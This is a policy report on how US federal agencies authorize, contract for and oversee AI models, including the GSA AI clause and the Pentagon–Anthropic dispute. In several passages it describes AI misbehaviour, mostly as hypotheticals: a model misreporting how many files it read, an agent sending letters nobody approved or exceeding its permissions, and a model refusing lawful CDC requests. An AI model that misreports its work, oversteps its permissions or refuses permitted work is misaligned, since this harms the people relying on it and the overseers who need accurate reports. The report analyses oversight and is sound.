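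The Department of War planned to introduce the CMMC program in four phases, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was due in November 2026, but the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended it on July 13. In the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies blamed the cost to small businesses. There were also too few assessors to complete the assessments in time.

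The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) then told contracting officers to remove or revise the CMMC requirements in both new and existing contracts. The suspension put off much of the independent checking, but contractors still have to meet the NIST standard, and the Pentagon can still ask them to assess themselves. A rule requiring an outside evaluation of every AI model could be suspended in the same way if the government wrote it before there were enough evaluators.

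Contractors that assess themselves may overstate their compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two surveys in which defense contractors were more confident of their compliance than their evidence supported. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell help with compliance and so have an interest in that result.

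SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for industry feedback drew more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. Those who answer such a request are mainly those who would have paid for the assessments. In late October, the task force reviewing the program outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

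The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the security of the computers on which an AI vendor keeps the Pentagon's information, so a vendor could fail because a laptop lacked encryption. It does not assess the quality of the vendor's model, and a vendor whose model invents answers could still pass.

### Did the paperwork displace security?

Officials' public statements about how long an ATO takes and how much compliance costs tend to be too vague to help vendors much in planning a budget. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, put the time at months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*. Davies called the costs of CMMC "prohibitive".

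Long approvals are a particular problem for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ATO takes nine months and the vendor releases a new model every three. When the official signs, the model the assessor examined is three releases old. The office can use the old model, which may have weaknesses the vendor has since fixed, or the new one, which nobody has assessed.

The procedure can also discourage repairs. Until 2022, a developer who wanted to make a significant update generally had to submit new documents showing how the changed system would comply, according to FedTech (2025). A team that has to repeat the paperwork for each update has a reason to save up its fixes and submit them together, which leaves vulnerabilities unpatched in the meantime.

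The Pentagon accepted much of this criticism. When the Department of War announced a replacement for the framework in 2025, it called the old one "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and said these limits had left defense systems vulnerable. The department had reason to criticize the framework it was replacing, but users made similar complaints. Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at the Navy's installations command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

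Defenders of checklists reply that much of security is tedious checking. Attackers do use forgotten accounts and unpatched servers, and a checklist is a reasonable way to find these weaknesses. A team that is free to decide which controls matter may dismiss the tedious ones.

As acting chief information officer, Arrington promoted faster approvals and announced the framework's replacement. After leaving the post, Arrington argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) against loosening the contractors' standard. These positions are compatible, since someone can want both shorter forms and an outsider to check the answers. To find out how much the paperwork helps, the Pentagon would need to compare break-ins at systems that had a full assessment with break-ins at similar systems that had a quick one.

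### Five reforms

The oldest of the current reforms is *continuous authorization*, in which an official authorizes a team and the production line that makes its software releases, rather than each release. An Air Force official approved it for Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, in April 2018, according to the *cATO Playbook* (2023) from Rise8, a company that advises on such approvals. Under the DoD CIO's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, the Pentagon continually assesses the team's processes, its skills and its use of an approved software platform. If all three remain in order, the team can release updates without asking again.

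The Pentagon extended continuous authorization to all the military services in 2022. By November 2025, FedTech reported that the effort had made much progress but still had plenty left to do. The September 2026 instruction made continuous authorization part of general software policy but kept periodic security tests by independent government testers.

Continuous authorization suits software that the Pentagon builds or closely supervises. Frontier models are built by vendors, often with methods they keep secret. To extend continuous authorization to the model itself, an authorizing official would need to know how the vendor trains and tests new versions, and keep checking that the vendor still followed those practices.

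The Software Fast Track uses AI tools to shorten the review of commercial software. Arrington announced it in April 2025 and said in May that implementation would begin in June. The DoD CIO's public library includes the memo on accelerating secure software and a summary of industry's comments on the Fast Track. The department's software plan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 included a separate task to develop a quick ATO process for online services, the form in which most offices would buy a frontier model.

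The old framework's replacement, the *Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and puts more weight on automated monitoring after a system goes into use. It has not removed the need for an official's signature. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, in force since February 2026, still define the authorizing official by reference to the old framework, and the September instruction still requires an ATO for online services. So far, the construct has changed the evidence officials should expect more than it has changed the decision they make.

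GSA started a similar reform for civilian agencies, *FedRAMP 20x*, in March 2025. Under the older procedure, a cloud provider writes a long explanation of how it meets each control. Under 20x, it uses automated checks to show that it achieves a shorter list of security outcomes, and it does not need an agency sponsor. GSA piloted 20x first for services with low-impact data and then for services with moderate-impact data.

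Congress ordered the only one of these reforms that is specific to AI. *Section 1513* of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write the framework into its contracts. The framework must address threats such as insiders, tampering with training data and the theft of models. A progress report to Congress was due within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The law also allowed the Pentagon to build on existing programs such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase a month after the report was due.

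Section 1513 protects the model from attackers, but none of the five reforms does much to ensure that the model itself behaves well.

### A secure chatbot that gives bad advice

Suppose the supply office gets its ATO and the staff start asking the model about more than memos. An airman asks whether bleach and an acid-based cleaner can go in the same leaky cabinet. The model's answer is yes, although the two can react to produce chlorine gas.

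The system has met all its security goals, because no outsider read the question, nobody altered the answer on its way to the screen, and the service was up when the airman needed it. "Integrity" here means that nobody has improperly changed the information, so an answer can be wrong and still meet that goal.

The authorizing official has a broader duty. Under the Department of War's definition, the official assumes responsibility for risks to individuals and other organizations as well as to the system's owner. Those risks include an airman breathing chlorine because of bad advice. But the assessor's report covers security controls, so it may not mention bad advice. The official would then accept a risk that nobody had described, whereas NASA's managers had data on Starliner's hot thrusters.

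The September 2026 instruction fills part of the gap. For each capability that uses AI, the organization must work out the risks of that particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, confirm satisfactory results before deployment and continue to monitor them. The instruction also has rules for AI that writes software. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that code from an AI counts as "unverified input" and that a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

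However, the benchmark rule is only as effective as the benchmarks, and the organization chooses many of the details itself. The supply office could test whether the model formats memos correctly and never ask it about bleach. Designing behavioral tests that would catch unsafe answers is harder than writing a rule that requires some test.

### A standard for software that can hurt people

The Pentagon has had a system-safety standard since 1969. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. It deals with mishaps, meaning unintended events that kill or injure people or damage equipment, property or the environment. Engineers ask what the system could do wrong even without an attack.

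For hardware, MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability, much as NASA's analysts did for loss of crew. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because engineers have no reliable way to estimate the chance of an error like the one in Starliner's clock.

Severity has four grades. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day of work or cause at least $100,000 in damage, and anything smaller is negligible. (There are matching grades for environmental harm.)

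Engineers find the software's degree of control in the left column of the following table and read across to the column for the severity. The number in that cell is the software's criticality index, and software with an index of 1 requires the most rigor.

| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
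| Semi-autonomous: controls the equipment, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backup safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: gives people safety-related information for their decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed the classification.

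The supply office's memos would mostly be at index 5. A mistake in a notice about parking spaces, for example, has no safety impact. But if the model drafts a memo on how to store ammunition, people will use it to make decisions about something dangerous. The software is then influential, and because a mistake could kill someone, the index is 3. The standard would call for an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture and for in-depth safety testing, even though the model only produces text.

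Suppose the office connects the same model to the base's logistics system and lets it run overnight without supervision. The model can start fuel pumps and direct automated loaders to put ammunition on trucks. If nothing can reliably stop a dangerous command in time, the software counts as autonomous. A fire or an explosion would be catastrophic, so the index is 1.

The office could add an independent program that blocks any load that combines explosives that should not travel together. That would make the software semi-autonomous, but the index for a catastrophic mishap would still be 1. To raise it to 2, the office would need someone or something else to complete each command, as well as independent backups for each hazard. A tired sergeant who approves every command without checking it would not be enough. If the worst the model could do was send blankets to the wrong hangar, the index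 would be 4, even with no supervision.

The ATO process would distinguish less sharply between these uses. Connecting the model to the logistics system is a significant change, so the office would have to reassess its security. The assessor would ask who can log in, what data crosses the connection and whether an intruder could send commands, but would have much less reason to ask what the model itself might do with the pumps.

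MIL-STD-882E also has limits. Under the standard, a model that invents figures for a readiness report has not caused a mishap unless those figures lead to an accident. The code analysis at index 1 also suits frontier models poorly, because their behavior comes mainly from billions of numbers set during training rather than from instructions an engineer can read. When a program leaves the work for index 1 unfinished, the standard treats the risk as high, and under Pentagon policy the service's top acquisition official must decide whether to accept it. That official can at least insist on giving the model less control.

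A vendor has to follow the standard only if its contract says so. An office that bought a chat service to draft memos would have had little reason to require it, so the vendor would not have to give the office a safety analysis if someone later connected the model to the fuel pumps.

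## What do civilian agencies in the United States now require of AI vendors?

Civilian agencies take their requirements for AI vendors from three OMB memos. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22 covers buying AI in general, and M-26-04 covers neutrality. Each agency has to turn the memos into contract terms. The Department of Energy wrote its own clause in 2026, and GSA wrote one for the contracts that other agencies order from.

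### What the memos ask for

M-25-21 has extra rules for "high-impact" AI. According to the Department of Energy's summary of the definition, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, privacy, health, safety or access to services such as housing and credit. Decisions about critical infrastructure and strategic assets also count. The category depends on how the model is used. A model that drafts the staff newsletter at a benefits office is not high-impact, but the same model becomes high-impact if its recommendations largely decide who loses a payment.

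For high-impact uses, the minimum practices include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. The agency is responsible for these, but it needs information about a model to assess it. So in the first draft of its clause, GSA asked vendors for whatever information an agency needed to complete its impact assessment.

M-25-22 deals largely with data and bargaining power. Contracts should settle who owns the data and the intellectual property, and should bar the vendor from training its commercial products on government data without explicit permission. Agencies must also favor AI developed in the United States.

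In M-26-04, OMB calls its truthfulness and neutrality requirements the "unbiased AI principles". The neutrality principle applies to a model's default behavior, so the model can still write a one-sided argument when a speechwriter asks for one.

To show compliance, a vendor supplies each language model with a basic set of documents that includes a model card, a user guide and an acceptable-use policy, which covers what staff may do with the model. The vendor must also provide a way to report bad answers, such as an invented date of birth in a caseworker's summary. For riskier uses, OMB also wants information on how the developer trained and tested the model, what controls the agency will have, and what any company between the developer and the agency has changed.

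### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 2026 shows how its contracting officers must apply these memos. Before the department asks for bids, the office that wants the AI completes an impact assessment and rates the system as low, moderate or high impact. A high-impact purchase needs the written agreement of the department's chief AI officer, a legal review and the approval of its cybersecurity staff.

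The letter does not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the policy to research. This is a large omission because the department does so much of its work through laboratories.

Where the clause applies, the vendor promises that it used reasonably designed processes to promote accuracy and that it will document where the model is unreliable, but it does not promise accurate answers. If the government reports repeated errors, the vendor must correct them at its own expense. The vendor also accepts that the model's outputs are "advisory only", a description that fits summarizing files better than sending letters.

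The clause requires periodic tests for bias, including "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. In these, the tester changes one detail of a question and compares the answers, for example by asking for the strongest case for a tax cut proposed by one party and then by the other. There is some doubt about who writes the tests, because the department refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites."

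If the government asks, the vendor must describe the standing instructions and safety policies that shape the model's behavior, and any red-teaming it did (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The clause does not specify how much red-teaming the vendor must do.

The Energy Department's terms on changes and remedies are fairly strong. The vendor must give written notice before a material change reasonably likely to affect the model's factuality, neutrality or safety, and must verify every year that the system still complies. A vendor that breaks the clause gets written notice and time to fix the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular features, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or use its other rights, including termination.

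### The Pentagon's templates

M-26-04 also applies to the military. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official in charge of contracting policy, sent guidance to its buyers on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procedures. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the guidance. The first is a memo in which the office that wants the AI selects the documents the vendor must supply. The second contains instructions for bidders on what to submit, and the third is contract language for the work statement.

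Complying with the White House's principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the templates to the purchase and its risk. The guidance also allows for the fact that a reseller can usually provide less information about a model than a company close to the developer. An office that buys a model through a reseller may therefore receive less documentation than one that buys the same model directly, even if the first office plans to use it for something more dangerous.

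### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 matters more than either of these because many agencies buy through GSA. GSA published a first draft in early 2026 to carry out M-25-22. (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, date it to March 6. The draft is marked February, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives January.) GSA set a March 20 deadline for comments and planned to add the clause to the next update of its Multiple Award Schedule. After companies asked for more time, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

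The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. It also gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the draft's timing to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand.

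GSA published a heavily revised draft in June. It said in its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that the subject was complex enough to need more comments before it chose between a deviation and a formal rule. It issued the final text as a class deviation at the end of September, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately, before it became mandatory on October 19.

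GSA (2026) did not plan to mark the changes in its rewritten regulations line by line and encouraged readers to compare the old and new wording with AI tools. The table below compares the main terms of the AI clause. The June column is based on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the last column is based on Will and on Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

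| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Contractors must make the most use they can of US-controlled models | Rules on foreign control need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
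| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate flowdown terms for four roles, such as developer and operator | Flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to meet the unbiased AI principles | The contractor must ensure that the model meets the principles | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers; most of the neutrality language is gone |
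| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same as March | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Most of the changes made the clause easier on vendors, but GSA also gave itself a broader right to suspend a model than it had in either draft.

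### Scope, data and flowdown

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business, such as a chatbot that an accounting firm uses to draft internal emails.

GSA and the Energy Department seem to treat office software differently. The Energy Department's letter gives Microsoft Office as an example of a common commercial product that may be exempt. GSA's June draft had an exception for word processors, but the final version of the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain a language model. Many federal employees will first use AI as a feature of software they already have, so GSA's approach covers AI that agencies could otherwise acquire without noticing.

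"Government data" means what the government puts into the model and what comes out. The clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how the government works. For example, staff at a trade agency might suddenly start asking a chatbot about steel prices in one country. Each question is harmless, but a steel trader who saw a log of several hundred could infer that a tariff is coming. Cloud hosts, maintenance companies and similar providers may access government data only as needed to perform the contract.

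A subcontractor that designs, deploys or runs the model must accept the clause if it handles government data. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download and never receives government queries does not count as a subcontractor under the definition. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. It can show compliance with their signed statements and a record of its own checks, so a good part of the evidence still comes from companies vouching for themselves.

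### Two notices

The contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The March draft set the same deadline for security incidents, and so did the June draft, according to PubKGroup. The deadline for violations is useful for failures that a vendor might otherwise delay reporting, such as a support engineer reading claimants' files without a good reason.

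A wrong answer from the model may not violate the contract, because the vendor only has to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. If a benefits office's model reports that it read 400 files when it read 300, the vendor could argue that it has broken no term and has nothing to report.

The second notice covers changes to the model. Within seven calendar days, the contractor must report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails (measures that keep a model from doing harmful things) or behavioral constraints, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully. Of the clause's terms, this one comes closest to addressing alignment, because it makes the model's behavioral limits part of what the customer has paid for.

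The seven-day notice is weaker than the Energy Department's, which must arrive before the change. In GSA's March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the deadline would never have started for a vendor that didn't test its new version for weaker guardrails. During those seven days, an AI agent with access to the benefits office's mail could also send many letters.

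The clause also protects agencies when models change. The March draft required vendors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause still combines notice of changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. An office with access to both models for a month could give them the same files and compare the summaries, which might reveal a problem the vendor missed.

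### Factual answers

The final clause requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model for factual questions, and to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The contractor also "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. GSA presumably meant that the model must do this, although the wording puts the duty on the contractor.

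The duty is awkward for resellers, which do not design or train the models they sell. A reseller could ask the developer for evidence and configure the product sensibly, but if the developer declines to answer, it is unclear what further efforts would be reasonable.

GSA had good reasons to drop its flat requirement that models be truthful. Nobody can yet promise that a language model will never state a falsehood, and a term that every vendor would immediately breach is of little use to the buyer. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually.

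However, a "reasonable efforts" standard would make any dispute about the vendor's conduct rather than the model's answers. To show a breach, the benefits office would have to prove that the vendor had done less than it reasonably should have, and the vendor holds most of the evidence. A maximum error rate on an agreed set of files would let the office check the result itself without requiring the vendor to promise perfection.

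### Tests, suspension and costs

The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. The March draft allowed it to test the model as government staff used it, with benchmarks it did not have to disclose, so that a vendor could not train the model to pass them. This right is useful only if an agency has staff who can design and run the tests.

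The government can suspend its use of the model at any time. An office can usually stop using a chatbot whenever it likes, so this right matters more once an agency has built the model into its daily work, because the agency can act on a suspicion without first proving that something is wrong. It can even suspend use over a test result that the vendor has never seen.

If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the costs of decommissioning the system, such as moving the agency's records to a replacement. This payment is limited to 25% of the value of the affected order. GSA has negotiated some prices below fifty cents per agency, and if the clause applied to an order worth 40 cents, the limit would be ten cents. Removing a model from an agency's systems costs the same whatever the agency paid for it, so the clause covers a smaller share of that cost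 when the discount is larger.

The clause also takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". Even if its standard terms let it change the model without telling anyone, the vendor must still give the seven-day notice. A developer's usage rules can still bind the agency where they don't conflict with the clause.

### Which terms set a measurable threshold?

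The final terms cover security, performance and behavior, though unevenly.

| Kind of safety | Main terms | Number in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who may handle government data; foreign control | None |
| Performance | Reasonable efforts at accuracy; notice when performance or truthfulness gets worse | Seven days to give notice |
| Behavior | Notice when guardrails or behavioral constraints weaken; government tests for safety and bias | Seven days to give notice |
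| All three | Notice of violations; liability for decommissioning costs | 72 hours; 25% of the order |

The numbers in the terms are deadlines for the vendor to write to the government and amounts it may have to pay. None sets a minimum level of accuracy or safety for the model, and the terms have no equivalent of NASA's limit on the risk of losing a crew.

The missing thresholds also weaken the deadlines. The vendor owes notice within seven days only if the guardrails weakened *materially*, and the terms give no scale for judging that. Suppose the vendor tests each version of the benefits office's model 100 times to see whether it will send a letter that nobody approved. The old version does so twice and the new one six times. The vendor can say the model still behaves properly 94% of the time, while the office can say violations have tripled. With only 100 attempts per version, a difference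 of this size could easily be chance. If 1,000 attempts per version had produced 20 violations before the change and 60 after it, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the two sides could still disagree about whether the change was material.

The Energy Department goes further by telling its buyers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in their requirements. It reasonably supplies no numbers, because a model that is accurate enough for newsletters may be far too inaccurate for nuclear safety reports. The office that wants the AI chooses the figure and the test, as it does under the Pentagon's benchmark rule. The department also doesn't mention a threshold for behavior, such as how often an agent may exceed its permissions.

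### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that many were about responsibility for a model that somebody else had made. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, argued that it could not answer for models it did not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because, it said, GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that a contractor that did not make the model cannot guarantee its neutrality or make the developer reveal its intermediate steps.

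This fairly describes the contractors' position, but it does little to reassure the buyer. If the main contractor cannot answer for the model and the developer has signed nothing, nobody is accountable for it. GSA kept the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause but replaced the duty of "due diligence" toward suppliers with "best efforts". It is not clear that contractors will find this easier.

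Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that publish their models. The June draft might have required such a developer to accept government terms for a product it gave away and no longer controlled. Nvidia said this would exclude open models from federal contracts. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that obligations "should follow the data". The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the flowdown terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish the numbers that make up the model but not the training data and code.

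GSA adopted Nvidia's principle when it limited flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data. It conceded less on foreign control. The exemption covers fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, but not models that are only open-weight. There is a security reason for this, since outsiders are more likely to find tampering when they can inspect how a developer trained the model.

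The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups also objected to the neutrality rules in a joint letter. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", but Will notes that a contractor must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles when the government asks. The clause no longer lists the principles, so a contractor has to look for them in the president's order and OMB's memo.

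Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. McSherry worried that an official could use the phrase to reject a vendor over material the official disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording on accuracy and objectivity still left some room for political pressure, though much less than the drafts had. A published test with a pass mark would leave even less, because the official would have to cite a score.

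Tillipman influenced the text more directly by proposing, at GSA's listening session in July, a test for which information about the government's use of AI deserved protection. The final definition of "government usage context" closely resembles that test.

In a brief public response to critics, a GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was using the comments to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify what contractors had to do and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The changes to scope, flowdown and liability support that account. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it and used a deviation to put the terms into effect before the formal rulemaking, where Palantir could press its argument about authority.

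### Which contracts contain the clause?

According to Alston & Bird, GSA meant the clause for the contracts it runs for the whole government, including the Multiple Award Schedule. An agency that signs its own contract with a developer does not automatically get these terms and has to write its own, as the Energy Department did.

GSA changes the schedule's terms through periodic updates called refreshes. According to Wiley, it planned to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026. It is unclear whether that refresh included the clause. For contracts already in force before October 19, GSA let contracting officers decide whether to add it. An agency that orders a model through a reseller therefore has to check the reseller's contract to see whether it is entitled to the seven-day notice.

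## Who limits military and intelligence use of a model, the buyer or the vendor?

GSA's clause mostly covers what the vendor does, but the hardest negotiations in military and intelligence work have been about what the buyer may do. In 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. (GSA's March draft made a similar demand for civilian agencies by requiring a license for "any lawful Government purpose".) Anthropic agreed to all but two uses, and the dispute over those two went to court.

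### Two exceptions

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was only a contractual promise. The commercial version of Claude has automatic safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic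 cannot see the scores.

For some time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, authorized Claude for impact levels 4 and 5, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

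### From deadline to designation

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

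More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the Treasury and the State Department also cut the company off.

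Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It cited a 2010 law that lets the department exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a four-page memo that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On March 4, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

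One official both negotiated the deal and assessed the risk, although the department's regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. At NASA, by contrast, the manager who needs a capsule cannot certify it alone.

### Two statutes and two results

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. The California court heard the case on the 2010 law, the President's order and Hegseth's announcement. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on a 2018 law about supply chain security.

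| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Temporarily blocks the designation under the 2010 law and both orders |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the exclusion under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law targets covert sabotage, and Lin saw no sign of that in a company that openly insisted on contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would be enough, and Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered one.

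A D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

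In late 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what its contractors supplied for them. Lin had ruled against the President's wider order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and by November GSA again listed the company's products for civilian agencies.

The cases were about whether the government could penalize Anthropic for its position. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could have bought another model. Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

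### What other vendors accepted

The terms that other AI companies accepted are harder to establish. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement on February 27, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater", but he was describing a rival's deal on the day Anthropic lost its own. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions these agreements without describing their terms. If the contracts follow Hegseth's January order, they allow any lawful use.

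A vendor that signs such a contract can still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look alike whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The model's training or filters caused the refusals, although the contract did not forbid the work. To compare how restrictive two vendors are, a buyer would have to test their models as well as read their terms.

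### NSPM-11

On June 5, while the D.C. Circuit was considering the case, the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. It does not name Anthropic, but several of its terms deal with the problems the Pentagon said Anthropic had caused.

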